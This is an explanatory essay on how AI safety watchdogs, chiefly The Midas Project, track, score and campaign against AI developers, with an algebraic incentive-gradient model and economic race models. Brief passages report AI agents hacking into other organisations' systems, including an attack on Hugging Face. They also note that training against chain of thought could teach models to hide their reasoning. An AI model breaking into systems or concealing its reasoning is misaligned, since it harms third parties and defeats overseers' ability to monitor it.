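# How AI safety watchdogs try to change AI companies, and whether it works

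## What do AI safety watchdogs do?

An AI safety watchdog is an organisation outside the AI industry that monitors how AI developers handle safety and publishes its findings. Developers are the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Safety here mostly means preventing severe harm from models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or that act outside the control of the people who run them. Watchdogs have no legal power over these companies. They work from a theory of change, a stated series of steps through which they expect their work to produce a result.

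The more a developer puts in writing, the more a watchdog can check. The most important document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google a Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, all three companies set tiers of risk, and a model that crosses into a higher tier triggers particular safeguards. Developers usually also publish a model card (or system card) with each new model, which reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. A watchdog can compare the card with the framework to see whether the company did what it said it would.

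Much of this paperwork goes back to voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliges a company to make. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight such promises at the White House, archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), and to help outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies undertook to act "immediately", but the text contains no procedure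 for checking that they did. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made similar promises on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The next year's promises were more specific. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" meaning the most capable models). They included all seven of the first White House signatories, along with Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each had to publish a safety framework by the next summit,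 which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, how the company would keep risks below them, and what it would do if a model reached one. In extreme cases, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, and they could withhold sensitive commercial information. Four more companies joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, ten of them from the original sixteen.

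A California law known as SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Companies still write their own frameworks, but failing to follow them, once only an embarrassment, can now bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

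### Four kinds of work

Watchdogs track changes to AI companies' policies, score and investigate the companies, and campaign for them to change their practices. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, does all four.

Tracking means recording a company's stated policies and noting when the wording changes or the company's practice departs from them. The Midas Project does this on a public dashboard called Watchtower. One entry concerns Google, whose framework commits it to new evaluations when a model update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026, Google shipped an updated "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro,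 so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on a new model. This inference from scores and dates may well be right, but outsiders cannot inspect the underlying model to confirm it, and most tracking work eventually faces the same limit.

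Some watchdogs publish scorecards, which grade one or more companies against a set of criteria. The website AI Lab Watch, which also lists developers' public commitments, has rated several companies against the same criteria. The *OpenAI Report Card* grades only OpenAI, against an agreement that the company signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for control by its nonprofit foundation "but not the intent", because nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. Anyone can check how many directors the boards share, but whether that overlap goes against the agreement's intent is the grader's opinion. Most scorecards mix checkable facts with opinions in this way.

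Investigations cover matters that a company does not describe in its policies. The OpenAI Files, a Midas Project publication, collects press reports and insiders' accounts of governance, leadership and internal culture at OpenAI. Reporters and officials can use it to find otherwise scattered material in one place.

In a corporate campaign, a group organises pressure on a named company to meet a stated demand, which campaigners call the ask. This may include petitions, open letters, social media posts or calls to the company's staff and customers. Other campaigners lobby legislators instead. ControlAI, a London group, wrote a British bill on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and consulted on an American one, according to a September 2026 TIME report quoted in Ji (2026), *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*. Ji is hostile to ControlAI and has since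 corrected the claim in that title.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI, published a long update on the company's conduct. In November, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, seeking a halt to further development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

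### Government institutes and evaluators

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, also examine AI models. They have public money and technical staff, and can sometimes test a model before its release, but they have depended on developers to give them access. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The American scheme for evaluation and early access, which President Trump set up by executive order in 2026, is also voluntary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

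Private evaluators work by agreement with the developer. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an eight-week arrangement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan attack on the arrangement, disputes METR's independence because of its connections to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Whether or not that charge has merit, an evaluator needs the developer's consent for each investigation.

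Journalists sometimes call METR a watchdog too, but METR is an evaluator. An evaluator may see a company's internal records and unreleased models, on terms the company has accepted. The Midas Project can publish without anyone's permission, but it relies mostly on what companies release, what insiders disclose and what company press offices tell it.

### The Midas Project

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024. He had worked at The Humane League, which campaigns for the welfare of farmed animals, and at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat. The project is named after King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. AI researchers use the story to illustrate what can go wrong when powerful systems have badly chosen goals.

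Johnston announced The Midas Project later in 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. His post said the group was modeled on the campaigns against battery cages for hens. Animal welfare groups had threatened to expose food companies that fell short of their customers' expectations, and nearly every large American food company had then promised to go cage-free, though Johnston noted that it was still unclear whether they would all keep the promise. He thought regulation was the most promising answer to AI risk but expected it to come too slowly. Meanwhile, he argued, public advocacy could push the least responsible companies up to the standard of the rest. He also planned to start with smaller targets, as animal groups had done when they campaigned against local restaurants that served foie gras before working up to McDonald's. The Midas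 Project began with Cognition, a start-up that makes a coding agent, and left the largest developers for later.

The Midas Project was very small. In a funding appeal in late 2024, it reported that Johnston was its only full-time employee, helped by volunteers, and that it had spent less than $25,000 since the summer. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Its largest institutional grant had been $31,000. Johnston was asking for another $119,000, and wrote that an extra $30,000 would be enough to hire a second person. Funders had told him that institutions found such adversarial work hard to support because of the legal and reputational risk.

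By 2026 he had colleagues at The Midas Project. Gallagher was writing for its newsletter, Model Republic, and the journalist Leighton Woodhouse told readers in *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* that he had taken a job making its YouTube videos. The Midas Project says most people who take part in its campaigns are still unpaid volunteers.

The Midas Project says it accepts no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, "nor from their leadership", and that it may decline any gift that could compromise its independence. The rule does not mention these companies' ordinary employees or their investors. Questions about who was behind the group began in the comments on its launch post, where one reader complained that the website did not show who ran or funded it. Johnston replied that he had posted under his own name and that annual filings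 would make the group's funding public. He also wanted to protect individual contributors, since the work could make powerful enemies.

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed both Johnston and The Midas Project about funding. According to Fortune (2025), Johnston wrote that he would gladly have told the company that Elon Musk, then in litigation with OpenAI, was not paying him. By his account, the demand also covered every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

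In the funding appeal, Johnston wrote that after its first year the group did "not have a strong track record of success on our key goals", meaning important changes in how AI companies govern themselves and evaluate risk. The Cognition campaign had led to an acceptable use policy, but not the risk evaluations it asked for. He blamed the group's small size, suggesting that companies do not take the threat to their reputation seriously when such campaigns are below a certain size. He would consider closing the organisation or moving it to related issues or strategies if clear signs of impact failed to appear.

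The admission is somewhat credible because it appears in a document meant to raise money. The explanation is harder to assess because, in its first year, a campaign that is too small to work looks the same as one that would not work at any size. Johnston did not say how large a campaign would have to be for a fair test.

### From a finding to a change of conduct

All these groups rely on the same four steps. The watchdog observes what a developer does and publishes what it has seen. Someone with power over the company, such as an employee, customer, investor or regulator, then reacts, and the company changes its conduct. Watchdogs take the first two steps themselves and depend on other people for the rest.

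In February 2026, the Midas Project compared OpenAI's release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and the Midas Project alleged that it had left out safeguards that this rating required, which would breach California's SB 53. The business press reported the allegation within days. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident of its compliance. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that in its judgement this model could not. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

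*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a further allegation that the Midas Project made in September. OpenAI had adopted a new governance framework in May, under which it would assign each new model a risk level in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project said the company had published no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again denied any breach, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, and pointed to the risk assessments in its system cards.

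In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes and opens with the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement, so the lawsuit is poor evidence that a watchdog's findings moved the state to act.

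## What does the incentive gradient model say about companies?

A watchdog's findings matter only if a company changes its conduct once other people have reacted to them. Watchdogs have reason to expect this if companies follow an incentive gradient, the direction in which a small change of conduct would most benefit a company, given present costs and rewards. The model comes down to four claims:

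1. Companies mostly make small adjustments towards whatever pays.
2. Safety work that nobody sees or rewards erodes.
3. Outsiders can change what pays.
4. Praise for partial progress matters as much as blame for falling short.

"Incentive gradient" is an informal phrase with no established theory behind it, and the people who use it seldom define it. It appears in a reader's comment on the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The newsletter had called voluntary commitments insufficient. The reader agreed that binding law would be stronger, but thought companies would have little reason to adopt safety frameworks if critics dismissed each one as soon as it was published. The reader wanted critics to make sure "the incentive gradient is rewarding steps in the right direction" instead. The reader may have been Johnston, because the comment lists the consequences of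 breaking a promise in much the same words he used elsewhere under his own name.

A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in AI and reasoning, used the phrase "incentive gradient" about safety teams inside the companies. The commenter thought a team's usefulness depended on whether it looked for valuable work its employer would not resist or simply followed the gradient. The commenter wanted staff to be able to ignore their company's incentives, whereas the newsletter's reader wanted outsiders to change them.

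In mathematics, a gradient is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. AI researchers use gradients to train models through many small changes, each of which reduces a measure of error. *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* compares AI developers to badly trained AI systems because the developers have far more money, talent and computing power than any single person and may have perverse incentives.

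### Why safety can go unrewarded

When he launched The Midas Project, Johnston called AI risk at least partly a market failure, where companies and customers each act sensibly for themselves and still produce a bad result. An arms race pushes even the most safety-minded developers to move fast and cut corners. Consumers tell pollsters that the industry should slow down, but this opinion is largely unrelated to their everyday experience of AI products, and they have no obvious way to express it through their purchases.

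The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. Many harms also fall on people who are not customers. If someone uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image, the person in the picture suffers the psychological and social harm. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

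Even when safety failures hurt a developer's customers, the developer may not earn enough from preventing them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, while the developer has only its fees at stake. The developer first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

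A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the developer gets some of the benefit back through higher fees. But it gets only the share it can win in bargaining, so it may invest less in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. The competing agencies generally invest more than this profit-maximising amount. Tsoy analyses only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The developer's share of the benefit from preventing catastrophes could well be even smaller, because most of the people protected pay no fees.

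*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that developers leave even basic precautions undone under competitive pressure. For example, few companies routinely report incidents. The post also cites Anthropic, which repeatedly and accidentally trained models against their "chain of thought", the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Such training could teach a model to hide what it is doing. The missing incident reports fit the claim that unrewarded work erodes, but the training errors are weaker evidence, since even a company that cared a great deal about safety could make them.

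Johnston cited nuclear power and genetically modified crops as evidence that outsiders can change what is profitable. He wrote that public advocacy played a major role in preventing their widespread adoption in the twentieth century, despite huge financial incentives to develop them. He thought both campaigns had gone further than was good for society. But the campaigns worked partly through government restrictions, so they do not show that pressure on companies alone would have been enough.

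### Praise and blame

Johnston's case for praise comes from his years in animal welfare. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, he described a press release in which the animal welfare group Mercy for Animals "commends" the restaurant chain Popeyes for promising to treat its chickens better. He doubted that whoever wrote it thought Popeyes had stopped causing animal suffering. The praise signaled to Popeyes and its competitors that a company would get credit for moving ahead of the others. If the group had responded by demanding more, companies would have learned that campaigners would punish them even when they made progress.

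Johnston was writing about a campaign that attacked Responsible Scaling Policies as inadequate and ran advertisements quoting AI leaders on the risk of human extinction. He thought it was good that these leaders spoke openly, and feared they would stop if campaigners used their words against them. Companies that had published no policy and admitted no danger would escape attention.

One commenter replied that AI leaders were very unlikely to go quiet, because they would lose control of the public discussion. He also suggested that campaigners could divide the work, with one group praising companies while a more radical group criticised them. Johnston accepted that radical groups can make modest reforms look more acceptable, but he saw no reason to think that attacking a modest reform makes companies more likely to adopt it. In his experience, he said, claims that cage-free eggs were a "scam"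 had only spread the belief that the reform was meaningless. The commenter changed his mind on that point. Both men argued from experience and analogy, and neither had data on how AI companies respond to praise.

### A formula for safety effort

A short piece of algebra makes the model more precise. Let *s* be the amount of effort that a company puts into safety. Each unit of effort brings the company a private benefit *b*, perhaps because its products fail less often or its staff are happier to stay. Outsiders add a reward *r* for each unit. The number *k* determines how steeply the cost rises. The company chooses *s* to maximise:

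(*b* + *r*)*s* − ½*ks*²

The benefit grows steadily with effort, while the cost grows faster and faster, since a sensible company takes the cheapest precautions first. A little more effort brings in *b* + *r* per unit and costs *ks* per unit. The difference, *b* + *r* − *ks*, is the gradient. While it is positive, the company gains by doing more, and when it is negative the company gains by doing less. The best level of effort is where it reaches zero:

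*s*\* = (*b* + *r*)/*k*

Suppose *b* = 2, *k* = 10, and nobody outside the company rewards safety. The company chooses an effort of 2/10, or 0.2. If public pressure adds a reward of *r* = 3, effort rises to 5/10, or 0.5. These numbers are invented, so only the comparison between the two effort levels is meaningful.

A company that makes small adjustments would approach 0.5 gradually. Suppose it changes its effort every three months by 0.02 times the gradient. At the start the gradient is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, so effort rises by 0.06 to 0.26. After the next step it is 0.308, and after ten steps it is about 0.47. If the pressure then stops, effort gradually falls back towards 0.2. A watchdog that wins a concession and turns to something else should expect to lose much of it, unless something deters the company from going back.

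Competition can cancel the gain too. If rivals speed up and every delay costs twice as much, *k* rises to 20, and the same pressure produces an effort of only 0.25.

We can also use the formula to compare praise and blame. A campaign could reward the company by 3 for each unit of safety effort, or penalise it by 3 for each unit its effort falls below 1. Either way, the company gains 3 from each extra unit and chooses an effort of 0.5. But after subtracting its costs, the company ends up with 1.25 under praise and −1.75 under blame, compared with 0.2 if campaigners had left it alone. So blame gives the company a stronger motive to fight its critics or get out of their reach. Tsoy finds a similar effect in regulation, where a strict minimum standard raises safety investment but lowers profits, which might drive the developer out of the market.

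If campaigners attack the partial step itself, as Johnston feared, *r* becomes negative. At *r* = −1, the company's effort falls to 0.1, half of what it would have been unprompted.

In practice, corporate campaigns often attach the whole reward to one ask. Without the reward, a company that raised its effort from 0.2 to 0.5 would lose 0.45, so it will agree if campaigners can make agreement worth more than that. If they ask for an effort of 1, the loss is 3.2. A campaign whose approval is worth 1 to the company would therefore succeed if it asked for an effort of 0.5, but get nothing if it asked for an effort of 1. In this model, small groups have a reason to ask for less than they want.

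### What the formula leaves out

The shape of the cost curve is an assumption, and it can affect the results. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which Tsoy discusses, also uses a quadratic cost (one that rises with the square of effort) and has one developer selling to one business. In that model, weak safety regulation can backfire and reduce investment. Tsoy adds competition and bargaining, uses a cost curve taken from machine learning research, and does not find this effect. Nobody has measured *b*, *r* or *k* for a real AI developer, so the formula can help us reason about the direction of a change but cannot forecast its size.

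The incentive gradient model also assumes that companies move in small steps, but many decisions, such as whether to release a model, are all or nothing. Companies that respond strongly to incentives can also plan well ahead. A start-up may spend heavily on hiring and training that hurt it for a year but benefit it for the next five. A developer that expects a strict law in three years might build up its safety staff now, although nobody is rewarding it yet.

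The formula assumes that a company knows exactly what safety is worth to it, but real developers have to guess. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies saw much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, largely because it made them more aware of the risks. If that is right, a sudden change of belief did more than a long run of small adjustments. However, the post bases its argument on a simplified model, not on company spending data.

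That post also points out that if outside funders pay for safety research the companies would soon have paid for themselves, the companies may do less of it, leaving total safety almost unchanged. The formula cannot produce this effect, because *b* stays the same however much safety work other people have done. To produce it, the formula would need a private benefit that shrinks as products become safer. The author concludes that money does more good funding policy advocacy, or ambitious research that companies have no commercial reason to do.

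#### Rivals

The model's most serious omission is probably competition, since it treats the company as acting alone. Economists have studied races between firms since around 1979, when work on patent races began. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a 2016 paper by Armstrong and colleagues applied this work to AI and described how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

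*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which several firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

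A watchdog's pressure on one developer will achieve less than the simple formula suggests if rivals take advantage of that developer's caution. But the same economists find that if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Outside monitoring presumably makes such a commitment more credible, which would give watchdogs some influence over companies they never campaign against.

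*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, two firms choose a speed at each moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and further progress becomes dangerous above a safety threshold. In one possible outcome, two equally advanced firms both pause when they are not too far above the threshold and race when they are well beyond it. Pausing becomes more likely if safety research advances quickly, disaster is more probable, or the firms care more about the future. Even very fast progress in safety does not rule out the outcome in which both firms race.

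*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes what appears to be the same model, which it credits to Fudenberg and Koh, and reports that such restraint is harder to sustain when companies' capabilities are hidden. A company that cannot see how advanced its rival is has less reason to trust a pause. Watchdogs might therefore help by making companies' capabilities better known, without changing what either company earns. But they can do only a little of this while they rely on what the companies publish.

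### Do only profit-maximisers survive?

Some critics accept that companies follow incentives but doubt that public pressure can compete with the money involved. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that only large technology companies and a few big investors can supply the enormous sums needed to train the most advanced models. These funders have to justify the spending, and a public company such as Microsoft could hardly put billions of dollars into a model that its developer might withhold out of altruism. It would do better to fund a less scrupulous competitor. The essay concludes that a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must behave as though it cares only about profit, whatever its founders believe.

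The essay's main example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, after Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff. The essay took this as proof that real power lay with Microsoft, which supplied the computing capacity, rather than with the board. It also cited reports that OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI received less computing power than other teams when supplies were short.

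Companies can still profit from safety. The essay accepts that a reliable model is often the best product to sell. The LessWrong commenter similarly argued that no developer wants customers to learn that its model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon. But in a race, reaching an important capability first may be worth so much that taking large risks becomes profitable. Companies will also resist outside control even when they want safe products, because compliance is expensive and freedom to act is sometimes very lucrative.

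The essay concludes that a safety framework will last only until it becomes inconvenient. It also argues, cynically, that companies publish frameworks to calm legislators and steer the debate towards rules the companies can accept. It cites Meta, which had no framework when the essay was written and did not seem to have suffered, as evidence that nobody punishes a developer for going without one.

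Johnston replied, after warning that he might be biased because he worked for a group that advocated better self-governance. If competition eliminated every company that did not maximise profit, he wrote, one would expect all large companies to pay the lowest possible wages and cut every corner, but many do not. He argued that managers make mistakes or get stuck in habits, and that large companies often have enough of a lead to afford some generosity. People with the same values may also run several competing firms, so that none gains an advantage by dropping those values. His example was Apple's promise to make its supply chain carbon neutral by 2030. The promise is expensive and no law requires it, but he thought there was a good chance that Apple would keep it and still lead its market.

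Johnston pointed out that investors had put money into AI developers with unusual restrictions. OpenAI capped its investors' profits, and Anthropic's corporate form allows it to pursue a public benefit as well as profit. These examples are a fair answer to the claim that investors would never accept such restrictions, but they don't show that the restrictions last. Johnston believed that OpenAI had quietly changed the details of its cap, and the company has since restructured.

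He thought a developer racing toward a great prize might take more risks as it got close, or might become more careful, because an accident could frighten away investors and staff and bring in regulators before it got there. He said he had not heard a good argument for which would happen. Later formal models do not settle the question either, because their results vary with the number of firms and the level of danger.

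Johnston also corrected the example of Meta, which had by then agreed to publish a framework. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta's framework appeared 17 months after Anthropic's. The "race to the top" is the idea that developers will compete to be the safest, and Anthropic often cites the spread of safety frameworks as an example. Meta would have had little reason to follow if frameworks brought no benefit. But 17 months is a long time in this industry, and the post argues that such competition is no substitute for binding minimum standards.

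### Why a promise might be hard to drop

In the formula, effort returns to its old level once the reward disappears. Johnston's reply to the essay supplies what is missing, a set of reasons why a company might keep a promise that no longer pays:

- **Hypocrisy.** A company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to the public, regulators, employees and business partners.
- **Bureaucratic lock-in.** Large organisations find it easy to create new teams and procedures and much harder to get rid of them.
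- **Legal liability.** If a company used its safety practices to advertise a product or attract investors, it may face claims of deceptive advertising, misleading shareholders or fraud.

The comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter gives the same three reasons and adds that voluntary measures have been a first step towards law in many industries. Legislators can make an existing practice compulsory, so the company can no longer choose to drop it.

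A company that raised its effort from 0.2 to 0.5 under pressure would save 0.45 by going back when the pressure ended. It stays at 0.5 if breaking its promise would cost more than that. The saving grows with the square of how far the promise goes beyond the company's own preference, so breaking a promise that goes twice as far saves four times as much. This would explain why companies keep many cheap promises and have most trouble with the expensive ones. A company that saves the money every year but suffers the embarrassment only once has even more reason to break its word.

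Each of the three costs has limits. A company looks hypocritical only if someone notices the change and tells other people, as watchdogs do when they track policies. Lock-in takes time to develop and protects the team or procedure, but not necessarily its influence. Johnston said he was no expert on the law and had no specific examples, but that part of his argument has become stronger since California's SB 53 made safety frameworks enforceable. The historical record can show whether developers have kept their promises when doing so became expensive.

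### Do leaders' convictions matter more?

Johnston's reply also gave a different reason why developers might not behave as the essay expected. He suspected that the people who run AI companies, and many who work in them, were unusually worried about the dangers of AI for reasons unrelated to money. Many had seen how important the technology would be well before other people did. If their convictions drive what the companies do, financial incentives are a poor guide to how the companies will behave.

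Companies differ even when they face much the same market, which gives this view some support. *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* mostly treats the developers as alike, but concedes that Anthropic puts more weight on safety than the others "by almost every standard". *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* finds it plausible that some companies spend more on preventing human extinction than their commercial interests can explain. Neither paper measures how much more. Anthropic may also have commercial reasons for its emphasis on safety, if its customers and recruits value a reputation for caution more than other developers' do.

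Leaders' warnings about AI don't help much in deciding whether their companies are motivated by self-interest or public spirit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that a purely self-interested firm could call AI potentially catastrophic and still spend billions of dollars building it, because its own withdrawal would not stop the others. Such a firm might also ask for regulation, since rules that bind every competitor relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that calls for industry-wide rules need not be a sign of public spirit.

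Restraint can also be in a company's commercial interest. In 2026, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported a call to slow the development of the most advanced models. They may have been sincere, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that, under some conditions, two firms that care only about profit would both choose to pause.

Company leaders with strong convictions still need revenue. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach cites an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the company struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure. To influence other companies by example, Anthropic has to remain one of the leading developers of a technology it considers dangerous. Dubach argues that as Anthropic becomes a more serious competitor for its rivals' revenue, they have less reason to copy its precautions.

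### How to tell the explanations apart

The incentive gradient model is useful only if *b* and *r* stand for things outsiders can observe at least roughly, such as money, staff, reputation and legal risk. With that restriction, the three explanations predict different things. If *b* could also include a chief executive's conscience, the model would fit any decision, selfish or principled.

| What happens | Incentive gradient | Only profit-maximisers survive | Leaders' convictions |
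|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure rises | Safety effort rises by an amount that depends on the pressure | The company makes cheap changes and resists costly ones | Little changes unless the critics persuade its leaders |
| Pressure ends | Effort slides back, unless breaking the promise is expensive | The company drops whatever gets in its way | Effort continues |
| A new chief executive takes over | Little changes | Little changes | Conduct may change sharply |
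| Several developers face similar rewards | They come to behave alike | They come to behave alike, or the careful ones fall behind | They go on behaving differently |
| Useful safety work is costly and invisible to outsiders | The company gradually does less of it | The company keeps only what protects its products | The company carries on with it |
| Legislators propose a costly law | The company's position follows what it stands to gain or lose | The company opposes the law or tries to weaken it | Leaders may support it at their own company's expense |

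The first two columns are close together because the views in them share the same account of companies' motives. They differ on whether outsiders can ever make safety profitable enough to matter beside the rewards of being first. If a company spent heavily on safety or gave up real revenue in response to a campaign, rather than just changing the wording on its website, that would count against the view that only profit-maximisers survive.

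The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a similar structure, but this is weak evidence about the companies' motives. Their leaders may share the same concerns, or Anthropic may have set an example that the others felt obliged to follow. Dubach suggests that large developers could also have arrived at similar policies separately, because they faced similar pressure from regulators. Even a company that cared only about profit would have published a framework if it hoped to avoid regulation.

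Timing is more informative. If a company changes its conduct soon after a campaign begins, while its leaders, products and the law stay the same, pressure is a good candidate for the cause. If the change follows an accident or a new law, it is harder to establish how much the watchdog contributed, even if it had been asking for that change for years. Costly work that the company does not advertise would be the best evidence of conviction, but it is also the evidence outsiders are least likely to find. They may learn of it only from former employees, who have their own reasons to praise or criticise the company.

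## Who can make a developer pay for neglecting safety, and how can it avoid paying?

A watchdog cannot fine a developer or take away its customers, so it has to reach people who can. Each of them can take something different from the company.

### Customers

Consumers can cancel their subscriptions and switch easily, because rival chatbots do much the same things. But few users read model cards. They hear of a finding through news coverage or social media, and only if someone can explain it in a sentence or two. A chatbot that gave a suicidal teenager bad advice is easy to explain, while a missing risk level in a safety framework is not. Large companies may be more vulnerable to boycotts than small ones, because people who are angry about Microsoft's AI can also avoid its other products. A researcher who had studied the anti-abortion movement suggested this to Johnston on the Effective Altruism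 Forum, having found signs that boycotting everything a company sells works better than boycotting one product across all companies.

Business customers spend more, but it is less obvious that they care about safety. When The Midas Project began its campaign against Cognition, a commenter on the forum said that animal groups seemed to have influenced only companies that sell to the public. Cognition might be extremely hard to press, because its coding agent looked more like a product for other businesses. Johnston replied that animal groups had had the most success with food-service providers, which supply institutions such as hospitals and universities. These providers have few customers, so a university that moves a multimillion-dollar contract to a competitor with higher welfare standards is a serious threat. Universities care partly because their students do, so public opinion affects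 the provider indirectly.

The commenter answered that the real target in that case was the university, and universities do serve the public. Johnston thought the target was whichever company the campaigners named and whose agreement would end the campaign. He also cited Chicken Watch, which tracks animal welfare promises and listed 586 from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. Some of the manufacturers sell under their own brands, but others, such as Perdue Farms, had made promises about their sales to other businesses. The commenter withdrew the objection.

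Those figures do not show how many of the promises the companies kept. The comparison also works better for some AI customers than for others. A university that buys chatbot licences for its students is in much the same position as one that buys their lunches. A software company that buys a coding agent may have no customers who ask which agent it uses, but it has its own reasons to worry about an agent that breaks into other people's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

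### Employees, investors and insurers

The same commenter suspected that AI developers worry much more than food companies about losing staff to competitors, and less about their public image. Few people can build the most advanced models, and rival developers bid heavily to hire them. Watchdogs can reach these people fairly easily because many follow arguments about AI safety online, where they also learn things about their own companies. When the subpoenas described below became public, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler guessed that almost nobody at the company had known about them.

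OpenAI has given way to pressure from its own people before. It had threatened to take away the equity of departing employees who refused to sign agreements not to criticise it, and it changed course after one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, went public. TheZvi's *OpenAI #15*, a commentary hostile to the company, credits it with correcting the mistake swiftly. Former employees can also take their concerns to officials. A group of them wrote to California's attorney general to oppose the company's restructuring (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Current employees have more to lose, because they often have shares as well as a salary.

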